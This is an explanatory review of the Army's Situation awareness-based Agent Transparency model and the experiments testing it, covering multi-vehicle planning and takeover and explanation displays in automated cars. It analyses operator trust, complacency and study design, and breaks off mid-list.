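# The Army's Agent Transparency Model in Automated Driving and Explainable AI

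## What is the Army's agent transparency model, and what was it built for?

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT model, is a scheme for deciding what an autonomous system should display to the person who supervises it. It sorts that information into three kinds: what the system is doing and trying to achieve, why it is doing it, and what will probably happen next. Chen, Procci and colleagues introduced the model in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), a US Army Research Laboratory technical report about military robots and unmanned vehicles. Researchers have since applied it or similar ideas to helicopter cockpits, assistive robots, automated cars and software that advises people on decisions.

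In this literature, an agent is software or a robot that chooses actions with some independence from its human user. The 2014 paper defines transparency as "the descriptive quality of an interface" that lets an operator understand the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. By this definition, an agent whose code is published can still be opaque to an operator who has ten seconds to decide whether to follow its recommendation.

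### One operator, several vehicles

The model was developed alongside a Defense Department programme, the Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative. One of its projects, IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), aimed to let a single operator supervise a group of air, ground and sea vehicles guarding a coastal base. Because one person can't steer that many vehicles by hand at once, the operator calls a "play", a ready-made template such as reconnaissance of a route with a given number of aircraft and ground vehicles, and planning software chooses the vehicles and their paths. Sometimes the software also proposes the play. Either way, the operator has to accept, change or reject the plan, often with little time to think.

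That is hard because the agent can compare the fuel, speed and sensors of every vehicle far faster than a person can, but the operator may know things that never reached the planning software, such as the contents of an intelligence report or something about the commander's intentions. So the operator should usually defer to the agent but sometimes overrule it, and needs a way to tell which to do.

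Chen and colleagues set out the possible results in the vocabulary of signal detection theory, a standard way of scoring yes-or-no decisions:

| The agent's plan is | The operator | Result | State of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | accepts it | hit (proper use) | calibrated |
| right | overrides it | miss (disuse) | distrust |
| wrong | accepts it | false alarm (misuse) | overtrust |
| wrong | overrides it and corrects it | correct rejection (proper disuse) | calibrated |

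They add a fifth case, in which the operator rightly overrides a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability, so that people accept good advice and reject bad advice. An experiment that counts only how often people follow the agent cannot measure calibrated trust, because the count includes both hits and false alarms.

### Where the three levels come from

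The SAT model combines three older ideas. The most visible is situation awareness (SA), which the human factors engineer Mica Endsley described in 1995 as a person's perception of what is around them, comprehension of what it means and projection of what comes next. Each of these, which Endsley numbered SA Levels 1 to 3, depends on the one before. An operator who has not noticed the fuel reading cannot work out that the vehicle is running low, and will not foresee that it will stop halfway. While SA describes the person's awareness, the SAT model uses the same three levels to set out what an interface must show for the operator to perceive, comprehend and project the agent's behavior.

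The belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent comes from computer science, where Rao and Georgeff set out the framework in 1995. A BDI program stores explicit beliefs about its surroundings, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has chosen). Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, later matched these terms to the SAT levels, with desires and intentions under Level 1 and beliefs under Level 2. They also state that the SAT model assumes the agent has a world model that represents its plan, the rationale for the plan and the expected outcome. This fairly describes how a BDI program works, and a designer can connect the display more or less directly to the stored items. The assumption is much less obviously true of a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by its designers.

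The model's remaining ingredient is a theory of trust in automation. Lee and See argued in 2004 that this trust develops from a person's understanding of the automation's purpose, process and performance, which Lee later called the 3Ps. Chen and colleagues explain them with an unmanned vehicle. Its purpose might be to detect threats along a route. Its process is what the algorithm does, for instance whether it only monitors an area or also identifies threats within a certain distance. Its performance is how well it works, for instance that it tends to be unreliable in one kind of terrain but marks threats accurately with its laser pointer. Lee proposed in 2012 that displays show all three, along with their history, in simplified graphics that don't give the operator too much extra to read.

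### The three levels in one recommendation

Suppose a sensor trips at the north gate of a base, and the planning agent recommends sending a particular drone there by a particular route.

SAT Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and its proposed actions. Here the display would show the goal (inspect the gate), the chosen drone with its position and fuel, and the proposed route on a map. FLEX-IT, a prototype control interface that Chen and colleagues cite, draws a proposed route as a dashed line and makes it solid once the operator confirms the plan.

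SAT Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints and affordances (helpful features of the situation) that shaped the plan. For example, the display might show that the agent passed over a closer drone because it has no suitable camera, or that the route bends to avoid a no-fly zone. The display can convey this information without text. In a design by Kilgore and Voshell, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle could arrive and more opaque the better its equipment suits the task. A large, faint icon therefore represents a vehicle that is close by but poorly equipped for the task.

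SAT Level 3 covers the projected outcome: the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in these predictions. For example, the drone should reach the gate in six minutes with enough fuel to return, but a headwind could slow it down, and the last weather report is hours old.

The levels overlap slightly. The 2014 paper lists past performance under both SAT Level 2 and SAT Level 3, which is reasonable because a record of failures in fog can both explain today's plan and help predict how it will go. So anyone comparing two "SAT-based" displays has to look at what each one contained.

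Chen and colleagues found less agreement in earlier research about uncertainty than about the other parts of the model. People misjudge probabilities near the ends of the scale. For example, a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it increases the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues therefore suggested ranges or confidence limits instead of single numbers, graphics where possible, and special training for users. They also advised designers of military displays to give the chance that a mission succeeds rather than the chance that it fails, because people make different choices when the same odds are presented as a loss. The Army's later experimental displays mostly showed uncertainty with faded or hollow symbols.

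### Two claims that tend to get lost

The 2014 report contains two claims that easily drop out when other fields borrow the model.

A display need not show all three SAT levels, because transparency may not be cumulative in the way Endsley's SA is. Chen and colleagues call the levels "simply different aspects" of transparency. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action (Level 1) and the projected outcome (Level 3) to make a good enough decision. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) also describes the levels as independent, and extends the model to two-way communication between human and agent.

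The Army's own experiments, however, mostly added the levels cumulatively. Participants saw SAT Level 1, then SAT Levels 1 and 2, then all three, and the write-ups describe transparency as "increasing" with each step. None of the planning studies described below tested a display with only SAT Levels 1 and 3, which is the model's own example of a shortened display and probably the most useful one for anyone designing for emergencies. The cumulative design also makes it difficult to say what SAT Level 3 would do for an operator who had not already read the reasons in SAT Level 2.

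Chen and colleagues also state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. If a display reveals that the agent is unreliable, the operator should trust it less. They hope trust will match the agent's reliability, from low for an unreliable agent to high for a perfectly reliable one. A higher score on a trust questionnaire is therefore not in itself a success, although many studies report it as one.

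They also expected more information on the screen to increase workload, because there is more to read. A designer can offset only part of this increase by having the software do the calculations for SAT Level 3.

### What happened when people used it

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the cumulative SAT levels on a simplified version of the IMPACT task, with college students as operators. For every mission, the agent offered a top recommendation and a second choice. In three of every eight missions, the top recommendation was wrong because the agent lacked information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, that the participant could read elsewhere on the screen. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions: one with SAT Level 1 only, one that added Level 2, and one that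 added Level 3 including uncertainty. Part of the agent's reasoning appeared as a pie chart of the weights given to sensor coverage, vehicle speed and vehicle capability in the plan.

The committee behind the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes the main figures:

| Step | Correct use of the agent | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Adding reasoning (SAT Level 2) | up 11% | up 12% |
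| Adding projection with uncertainty (SAT Level 3) | up a further 2% | up a further 14% |

Giving people the agent's reasons helped them both accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding projection and uncertainty did very little to help them accept good plans, and the experimenters reported an increase in correct use only from adding reasons. SAT Level 3 did help people catch the agent's mistakes. Cha and colleagues later called its effect on performance in this experiment minimal, which is consistent with the 2% for accepting good plans but hard to reconcile with the 14% for catching mistakes.

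Neither workload nor response time went up, which was surprising and probably attractive, since earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but required more effort and slowed decisions. Trust in the agent also rose, but by the standard of the 2014 report that proves little, because the agent was wrong in more than a third of the missions. Better evidence that trust was calibrated is that participants rejected more of the agent's bad plans and accepted more of its good ones.

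Because the experiment added projections and uncertainty together as SAT Level 3, it could not show which of them produced the gain. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) added them one at a time in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, again with a simulated agent and a base to defend. Their simplest display had SAT Levels 1 and 2, the next added projections, and the last added uncertainty. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, participants performed best with the last display. Workload again stayed level, but this time people took longer to respond, presumably because they were reading the extra material.

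It also doesn't quite isolate the effect of showing uncertainty. According to Cha and colleagues, hollow circles on the display marked doubtful predictions, and yellow text next to them gave the cause of the doubt, such as an unknown road condition. Participants in that condition learned why a prediction was doubtful, so the benefit may have come partly from the explanation. The designers had also changed the layout since the Mercado experiment, in which participants had to compare the two plans one after the other. The new screen put both plans side by side on one chart, so differences between the two studies could come from the layout as easily as from the content.

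However, in studies of the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that accompanies infantry, adding uncertainty to the robot's projections did not further improve situation awareness. The researchers used questions in the style of the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which freezes a simulation and asks questions with known right answers, such as what the robot is trying to do and where it will be next. Mercado and colleagues scored decisions instead. The two measures can give different results because a person may understand the agent well and still choose badly, or choose well by luck.

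### A reason helps, and its age does not

The most instructive of the Army's experiments varied only SAT Level 2. It used RoboLeader, an agent that manages a small team of robots for a human supervisor. Earlier work had shown that RoboLeader reduced the supervisor's workload, but that people tended to accept whatever it suggested when it was highly autonomous. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether giving reasons for the suggestions would prevent this. They measured complacency as the number of wrong suggestions a person accepted.

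In their first experiment, sixty participants each guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city in three missions. While they watched camera feeds for threats and answered messages from a commander, RoboLeader proposed six route changes per mission. Two of every six were wrong. To catch the errors, participants had to check icons on the map against the commander's messages, which might include news that the hazard ahead had already cleared. One group of twenty received only the recommendation. A second group of twenty also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The remaining twenty received the recommendation, the reason, and the age of the information behind it, for instance one hour.

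Participants who were given no reasons for the suggestions accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong ones, about as many as they would have by tossing a coin. Those given reasons accepted 1.14, but those also told the age of each reason accepted 2.65, so adding the age removed most of the benefit. Of the eight participants who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six were in the group without reasons.

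Wright and colleagues think the participants could not tell how to interpret the age of a report, although it is useful to a supervisor because fog seen six hours ago is a weak reason for a detour. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a companion analysis of eye movements and responses, suggests that the two poorly performing groups erred for different reasons. Those without reasons were probably complacent, while those with the most information were more likely overwhelmed. If so, a count of wrong acceptances combines two problems, one that calls for more information and one that calls for less.

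The group that saw only reasons supervised RoboLeader best but trusted it least. On a scale from 12 to 84, its trust scores averaged 54.4, compared with 58.6 for the group with no reasons and 61.6 for the group that saw both reasons and the age. Only the difference between the two groups with reasons was statistically clear. Wright and colleagues had predicted that reasons would raise trust, but lower trust is roughly what one would expect from the 2014 report, since RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time.

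However, over all eighteen suggestions, right and wrong, the group given reasons scored 15.7 and the group without them 14.1, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most people in every group accepted most of the good suggestions, so the effect appeared mainly with the bad ones. In a second experiment, participants could also see the hazards along the alternative route. RoboLeader's reasons then made little difference to complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Reasons seem to be most useful to operators who have little other information.

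### Where the model went next

In July 2021 Chen, the 2014 report's lead author, reviewed research on the SAT model in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021). The paper lists work that used the model with small ground robots, an assistive robot for older adults, an agent that adapts to a helicopter crew's workload, and robot swarms. Defence researchers in Australia had also run their own mission-planning study. Chen reported that performance improved as transparency increased, without a significant rise in workload, but included a warning from the Australian study that projections may lead people to overtrust an unreliable agent. The open problems Chen listed include transparent displays for systems that keep learning after people start using them.

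The Army has continued to study transparency in aviation. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) examines how transparency and handoffs affect pilots' workload, situation awareness and trust.

Chen's list also includes explainable AI, the effort to make AI systems' outputs understandable to their users. The examples are a fake-news detector, a "junior" agent that helps human analysts look for cyber threats, and a planetary rover with a framework that Chen calls similar to SAT. These applications are some way from the model's original use. The National Academies committee distinguishes display transparency, which helps a person follow a system in real time, from explainability, which gives the reasons for a decision or recommendation afterward. The IMPACT and RoboLeader displays served an operator in the middle of a mission. Someone reading why a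 program flagged a news story usually has more time, and the program may be a learned system with no stored plan to display.

The list also includes two studies on automated driving, though Chen classes them as general transparency research rather than work based on SAT. The driver's problem still closely resembles the operator's. In conditional automation (Level 3 on the scale set by the engineering body SAE International), the car drives itself and the person may look away, but must take control on request. The car's signal to do so is called a takeover request, and the time it allows is the time budget. Operators in the IMPACT experiments had the mission on the screen from the start, whereas a driver who has been reading a book has to rebuild the whole picture of the road within the time budget and then steer.

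## How do takeover displays in automated cars use the three levels?

In the Army's planning experiments, the agent's vehicles carried out whichever plan the operator chose. A takeover request usually offers the driver no plan to accept or reject, because the driver must take over from the car.

Kim, van Egmond and Happee (2021), in *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance*, divide a takeover into steps that each take time. The driver has to notice the signal, drop the other activity, get hands and feet into position, rebuild situation awareness (SA) and become alert enough to drive. They cite an estimate that a safe handover needs at least ten seconds, but several of the experiments below gave drivers six or seven.

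Takeover displays in papers that cite the SAT model mostly show something different from what its three levels would suggest. Level 1 would include that the car is about to hand over control and whether it is still steering in the meantime. Level 2 would give the reason the car can't continue, for example that its cameras have lost the lane markings. Level 3 would predict how soon the car will reach an obstacle if nobody acts and whether it will brake by itself, and would include how certain these predictions are.

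### One takeover request, second by second

Chen, Li and Chen (2026), in *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, designed an augmented reality head-up display that shows the levels at set times, using graphics overlaid on the driver's view of the road. (Neither Chen is an author of the 2014 Army report.) The time budget is 7 seconds, from the takeover request to the moment the car could hit the obstacle. At 50 km/h, the obstacle is about 97 metres away when the request appears.

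At 0 seconds, the driver sees a warning icon and the words "Please take over". The designers call this the "what" layer.

At 1.5 seconds, the display adds the "why" layer, which shows a hazard icon with the text "Vehicle breakdown ahead" and highlights the stopped vehicle in orange. By then the car has travelled about 21 metres.

At 3 seconds, the "how" layer adds a cyan line showing the path to follow and the text "Please change lanes to the right". All three layers then stay visible until the 7 seconds end. The driver has 4 seconds and about 56 metres left to read the advice, check the right-hand lane and steer.

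The information appears in the order of Endsley's three levels of SA because people are thought to take in a situation in that order. It is less clear whether the timing suits real drivers. In a simulator experiment described below, drivers switched off the automation on average about 1.5 to 2.5 seconds after a spoken request ended. A driver that quick would already be in control when the recommended manoeuvre appeared.

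### Advice in place of a forecast

Chen, Li and Chen present "what", "why" and "how" as the three levels of the SAT model, but "what" matches its level only loosely, and the other two match poorly.

The message "Vehicle breakdown ahead" gives a cause on the road, whereas SAT Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning. The car has detected the stopped vehicle and can draw a path around it, but the message doesn't explain why the car won't drive that path itself. The path might cross a solid line, or the sensors might not reach far enough back in the right-hand lane. A driver would particularly want to know about a sensor limit, because it affects whether the advice is safe to follow.

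"Please change lanes to the right" is an instruction without the forecast or the uncertainty that SAT Level 3 calls for. A forecast closer to the model would be that the car will reach the stopped vehicle in four seconds and that the right-hand lane will probably stay clear for longer than that. An instruction can be wrong, and a driver who gets only the instruction has nothing to check it against. In the RoboLeader experiment, people who received recommendations without reasons accepted about half of the wrong ones.

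A driver with four seconds to take over may well need an instruction. But an experiment with this display would test the instruction, so a good result would not be evidence for showing people an agent's predictions.

Other designers have also substituted advice for prediction at Level 3. Xie and Yuan (2024), in *The Impact of Autonomous Driving Takeover Assistance Information Design*, describe the SAT model and then build three levels of their own, which also cover traffic and navigation. Their third level, "behavior prediction", contains a forecast of whether a takeover is imminent, but during the takeover it contains recommended actions. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *Design of Proactive Interaction for In-Vehicle Robots Based on Transparency*, define SAT Level 3 as the agent's projection of the future, but in their experiment a dashboard robot instead gives a suggestion or asks a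 question while the person drives manually.

Zang and Jeon (2022), in *The Effects of Transparency and Reliability of In-Vehicle Intelligent Agents*, also define the levels as the Army does, but they sort the spoken messages into "what", "why" and "how", where "how" means how the system knows about an event or will react to it. They cite an earlier driving study by Koo and colleagues in which "how" and "why" messages both explained the car's imminent actions. "How" has therefore referred to the car's action, the car's source of knowledge and the driver's next move.

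| Source | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army report of 2014 | agent's goals, state and actions | agent's reasoning and constraints | agent's predicted outcomes, with uncertainty |
| Chen, Li and Chen | request to take over | hazard on the road | manoeuvre recommended to the driver |
| Xie and Yuan, during takeover | request, control status, traffic, map | explanation of the system's behaviour, analysis of the hazard ahead | actions recommended to the driver |
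| Wang, Yue and colleagues, speeding task | detection of the speed | "you have exceeded the speed limit" | "Slow down please" |
| Zang and Jeon | what is happening or what to do | why the driver should listen | how the system knows or will react |

### What the eye tracker recorded

Chen, Li and Chen compared the staged timetable with a version that showed all three layers at once. They also compared still graphics with animated ones, in which the icon pulsed and the path line flowed forward. They did not vary the number of levels. Twenty-one people aged 20 to 30 watched eight videos of about 14 seconds each on a desktop monitor while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Participants were told to watch the scene naturally and make no physical response, so nobody took over.

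People looked at the takeover information 3.2 times on average when it appeared in stages and 6.5 times when it appeared all at once. They also rated the staged version easier to use, at 78 out of 100 against 70. When the graphics were still, people first looked at the information after 0.28 seconds in the staged version and 1.48 seconds in the all-at-once version. When the graphics moved, they took about 0.92 seconds with either version. Acceptability ratings for the displays did not clearly differ.

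Fewer looks could mean that viewers searched less or, as Chen, Li and Chen acknowledge, that there was less to look at for the first three seconds. The staged version also scored slightly higher on understanding the car's intentions (5.36 against 5.11 out of 7). However, one of the three questions behind that score asked whether the order of the information matched the viewer's thinking, which favours a display that presents information in sequence.

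The display was also purely visual, and the participants were already facing the screen, whereas a driver might be looking down at a tablet. In one experiment that Kim and colleagues tabulate, people playing a tablet game took 6.91 seconds to press a button after a visual signal and 2.24 seconds after a sound. A driver who took 6.91 seconds to respond to a 7-second request would have almost no time left to steer. A car would therefore need to add a sound, which might change the result for staged graphics because the sound would already have conveyed the "what".

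### Telling drivers everything, or waiting for them to ask

Designers can also put the explanation into speech, which leaves the driver's eyes free but takes time to hear. Zang and Jeon tested two spoken agents. A "push" agent gives the whole explanation at once. A "pull" agent gives only the first item, such as "Please take over", and adds the rest if the driver says "more information".

The analysis used data from 25 college students in a moving-base simulator, where a small humanoid robot beside the driver spoke the messages. Each student drove once with a push agent and once with a pull agent. All of the agent's messages were accurate for 13 students, and 60% were accurate for the other 12. The experimenters paused the simulation to ask SAGAT questions, and also measured takeover time, steering, speed, workload and trust.

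Takeover time did not differ by delivery or by accuracy. Drivers asked for the pull agent's extra information on fewer than 20% of the occasions when they could, so for most events the experiment compared a full explanation with little more than a bare request, and the full explanation did not change how quickly drivers took over.

The order of the drives weakens this conclusion. Everyone drove with the push agent first, because Zang and Jeon wanted them to learn what they could ask for later. Practice in the first drive could have made people faster in the second and hidden a disadvantage of hearing less. With 25 drivers, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

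Delivery may have affected the driving itself. With the accurate agent, drivers reached a higher maximum sideways acceleration after the full message (1.11 metres per second squared) than after the short one (0.75), so they probably steered more sharply. There was no clear difference with the inaccurate agent. Because this was the only clear result among many measures of speed, acceleration and steering, it may be a chance finding.

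Accuracy had more effect on what drivers noticed. Those with the accurate agent scored 0.81 on questions about what was around them, against 0.64 for those with the inaccurate agent, and they reported less effort. The two groups' trust ratings did not clearly differ, although calibrated trust would have been lower for the inaccurate agent, which gave wrong information 40% of the time while the other was always right. Zang and Jeon suggest this is because people new to the simulator began with a high level of trust.

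In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) ran a similar experiment with thirty drivers, fifteen for each level of accuracy.

| | Zang and Jeon | Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 25 | 30 |
| Accuracy of the agent | 100% or 60% | 100% or 67% |
| Takeover time, push against pull | no clear difference | no clear difference |
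| Takeover time, accurate against inaccurate | no clear difference | 1.54 s against 2.45 s |
| Trust questionnaire | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Preferred the push agent | 84% | 60% |
| Order of drives | push always first | push always first |

The delay with the inaccurate agent is the largest effect on takeover time in either experiment. Taylor and colleagues think drivers who heard something doubtful looked at the road again to check it before acting. If so, a wrong explanation slows drivers down even when they aren't fooled by it. The absolute times can't be compared between the two experiments, because Zang and Jeon timed from the start of the spoken command, while Taylor and colleagues timed from the end of the words "please take over".

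The "higher behavioral trust" in the title refers to how often drivers obeyed a takeover request. If they ignored it, the simulated car avoided the obstacle by itself. With the push agent, drivers obeyed about equally often whether or not its information was accurate, but with the pull agent, those who had the inaccurate version obeyed less often. Taylor and colleagues conclude that full explanations made people overtrust an unreliable agent.

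Drivers ignored only nine of 240 requests, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. It is also doubtful that obeying was a mistake. The car made its requests when the automation reached its limits, for example in fog or at roadworks, so a driver who took over after hearing a partly wrong explanation still acted sensibly. In signal detection terms, taking over looks more like a hit than a false alarm.

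Drivers' preferences are a poor guide to which agent is safer. Most people in both experiments preferred to hear everything at once, although some in the later one found the full message distracting. Wang (2024), in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested three speaking agents with 39 drivers, who again preferred more information but may have responded more slowly to hazards when they received it. Kim and colleagues also found mixed results when they reviewed 25 simulator studies of takeover interfaces. Changing the interface shortened takeover time in seventeen cases, had no clear effect in eight and lengthened it in three. In all three, the designers had added something visual to a signal that drivers heard or felt.

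### Adding one level at a time

Experiments on push and pull delivery and the eye-tracking study hold the available information constant, so they cannot show which SAT level a driver needs. Xie and Yuan, at Wuhan University of Technology, varied the levels. They showed twenty drivers three versions of an instrument-panel display: one with only basic information, one that added explanation, and one that added both explanation and recommended actions. Ten drivers had less than five years' experience and ten had more.

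Each driver completed three rounds in a simulator. The car drove itself along a highway towards roadworks for five minutes. When it was less than 6 seconds from a collision, a voice told the driver to take over immediately.

| Display | Successful takeovers | Braking rate | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic information | 60% | 30% | 5.02 s |
| With explanation added | 80% | 15% | 4.48 s |
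| With recommended actions added | 90% | 5% | 4.21 s |

A gain of 0.8 seconds is useful when less than 6 seconds are available. According to Xie and Yuan, inexperienced drivers got most of the benefit from the third level, and their situation awareness scores were also higher with it. Experienced drivers gained little from it, and one in ten did not want to follow the advice. Xie and Yuan therefore recommend all three levels for inexperienced drivers and only two for experienced ones.

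This seems plausible, since an experienced driver who knows that roadworks block the lane probably doesn't need a computer to suggest changing lanes. The evidence is weak, though. If the success rates are shares of the twenty drivers, the increase from 80% to 90% represents two people, and splitting the drivers by experience leaves ten in each group. Xie and Yuan report no statistical tests for these figures. They also don't say that they varied the order of the displays, so the steady improvement could come partly from practice. Their awareness questionnaire is called SAGAT, but it used five-point ratings instead of questions with right answers.

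Because the third level was advice, the result shows at most that inexperienced drivers do better when told what to do. It doesn't show whether they would benefit from the car's predictions.

The Army report suggested that a person short of time might need only SAT Levels 1 and 3. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which, under time pressure, those two levels led to better SA and performance than all three, although all three produced more trust. None of the takeover experiments here tested Levels 1 and 3 with a forecast as Level 3. A simple experiment could compare displays that show the takeover request and the time to collision, with and without a reason.

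### Showing doubt before the request

A car could also spread the information over the minutes before a takeover. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, tried this with uncertainty, the part of SAT Level 3 that takeover displays usually leave out. Their instrument panel showed a stylised beating heart with a number beside it. The heart beat 50 times per minute when the automation was most certain and 140 times when it was least certain, and the panel flashed red for half a second each time the rate rose.

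Thirty-four people took part, some with the display and some without. After at least half an hour of practice, they rode for twenty minutes along a simulated British motorway while searching for targets on a tablet. Fog varied the visibility between about 90 metres and a kilometre, and the heart rate changed with it. The car made a single takeover request, 7 seconds before a collision. Kunze and colleagues chose a single failure because frequent failures would have been unrealistic and kept people unusually alert.

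Drivers with the display matched their trust more closely to the conditions, had better situation awareness before the critical moment and took over more safely. They also adjusted how they divided their gaze as the uncertainty changed. Kunze and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Helldin and colleagues with a similar outcome. Its display used seven bars to show how well the automation was performing. Drivers who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer than those who did not, but still took over faster.

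The heartbeat display significantly raised workload and made people worse at the tablet task, whereas workload stayed level in the Army's planning experiments when the displays added uncertainty. This is probably because an operator's screen is part of the job, while the heartbeat competed with what the driver was doing instead of driving. Having to keep checking a display also reduces the freedom that conditional automation gives drivers. Kunze argues in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving* (2019), that existing uncertainty displays need focused attention, so a driver who is busy with something else will probably miss changes.

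The heartbeat conveys only part of SAT Level 3. It shows that the automation is less certain than before, but not what may go wrong or how soon. The signal was always correct because the experimenters tied it directly to fog density. A real car would have to estimate its own uncertainty, and the estimate could be wrong.

### When no request comes

All the displays so far depend on the car detecting that it has reached its limits, which it does not do in a silent failure. For instance, the software may fail to register a pedestrian, or plan a path that conflicts with one, and drive on without a warning. The SAT model offers little protection here. An undetected pedestrian does not trigger a handover, and an accurate report of the car's state would show a clear road, a sensible plan and a forecast with little uncertainty.

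Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether drivers could catch such errors if they saw what the software had detected and what it was about to do. The simulated car was only partially automated (SAE Level 2), so the driver had to supervise it throughout. Forty-eight drivers each used one of four head-up displays, by day or by night:

- no added graphics;
- coloured boxes around every object that the car had detected;
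- a green line that showed the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds;
- both the boxes and the line.

Each driver met six silent failures on a city route, in which the displays gave no alarm. In a failure of this kind, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked vehicle. A driver with the boxes had to notice that one was missing, and a driver with the line had to notice that it ran through somebody. Drivers with both could see both signs. The experimenters recorded a takeover when the driver turned the wheel by more than ten degrees or pressed the brake past a tenth of its travel. Drivers rated their own SA, trust and feeling of safety after each event.

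Compared with no graphics, the boxes raised drivers' self-rated SA by 0.61 points on a scale that runs to 7, but the boxes and line together did not clearly raise it. Drivers with both rated their SA 0.45 points lower than drivers with the boxes alone. The extra graphics may have cluttered the view.

Drivers took over in time in 186 of the 218 failures that Wang, Yan and colleagues analysed. They succeeded more often by day than by night, and more often when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden at first. The type of display had no statistically clear direct effect on success, but the researchers found an indirect one. The displays raised SA, and higher SA went with more successful takeovers.

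The indirect effect depends on ratings that drivers gave after the event, when they already knew whether they had reacted in time. Drivers who have just avoided a pedestrian may well rate their awareness higher because they succeeded, so the causation could run in either direction. Wang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such answers. Only twelve drivers used each display, and all of them had practised on a silent failure beforehand, so they were better prepared for the car to fail without warning than most drivers on a real road would be.

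The trust ratings are more worrying. Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car more than those with no graphics, by 15.5 points with the line alone and by 20.8 points with the line and boxes. The average score across the experiment was 45.7. Wang, Yan and colleagues treat this higher trust as an advantage of showing the path. But drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed to respond to a hazard, and the display could show the path running into that hazard, so by the Army report's standard their trust should have fallen.

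These drivers were also supervising the car, as SAE Level 2 requires. In conditional automation, the driver may be reading when the software misses a pedestrian, and the absence of a box around the pedestrian will not prompt the driver to look up.

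## Do explanations built on the levels help people riding in an automated car?

People in an automated car may also want an explanation when the car needs no help from them. A car that stops on a clear street, or changes lanes long before its turn, can be driving correctly and still look faulty to someone who can't see the cause. Riders don't take over in these cases, so researchers mostly judge the explanations by asking riders how much they trust the car, how safe they feel and how well they understand it.

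### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

Work on such explanations began separately from the Army's model. In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 university students drove a simulated 12-kilometre course in a car that braked by itself to avoid a collision. About a second before it braked, one group heard how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

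Students who heard only "Car is braking" strayed over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, against 1.06 times for those who also heard why. Koo and colleagues suggest that the announcement alone made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully. Straying over the road edge was the only one of six safety measures that showed a clear effect.

Students who heard a reason also rated the car better on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability. Koo and colleagues add that the combined message made people feel worst, but their averages are hard to reconcile with this. They state that higher scores mean better feelings, yet the group that heard the combined message scored higher (15.6) than the people they describe as feeling best (11.8).

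These students were steering throughout, so the result about road edges doesn't apply to riders, though the preference for reasons might. *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving* is a dissertation with four experiments, two of them in a real car that drove largely by itself on public roads. People in all four strongly preferred to be kept informed, but too many messages overwhelmed them.

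### Six puzzling manoeuvres

Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, tested three levels of explanation: what the car had perceived, how it interpreted this, and what might happen next. They recruited 340 licensed US drivers through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to seven groups. A control group received no explanation. The other six received the first level, the first two or all three, either as text or as text with a synthetic voice.

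Participants watched six simulated rides of 30 to 45 seconds in which the car did something puzzling. In one, it stopped well short of a green light because an emergency vehicle was coming. In another, it braked hard to slow to the speed limit. Each video paused partway for three SAGAT-style questions, so a perfect awareness score was 18.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness | higher than the control group at every level, with no clear difference between levels; slightly higher with speech |
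| Trust | highest with two levels, and clearly above the control group, one level and three levels |
| Workload | higher with two levels than with one or none |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | in text alone, higher with one or two levels than with three; three levels were more satisfying with speech |

The awareness result is the largest, but some of it may come from participants reading the answers in the messages. In the practice video, one question was about what had caught the viewer's attention, and the right answer was the pedestrian's intention to cross the street. A second-level message in one of the test videos uses almost the same words. Participants also had no other task, so they could watch the road throughout, as most people would not do on a ride.

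The effect on trust was much smaller. The level of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation in trust scores, and the differences came mainly from the groups with text alone. Avetisyan and colleagues think workload rose at the second level because people were actively interpreting the scene. That is possible, but people given three levels of explanation read the same messages plus one more, and their workload did not clearly differ from the control group's.

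One of the videos suggests why the third level added so little. The car stops abruptly on a city street and waits, and a few seconds later a pedestrian crosses behind a bus. The messages were:

- first level: "Running pedestrian detected";
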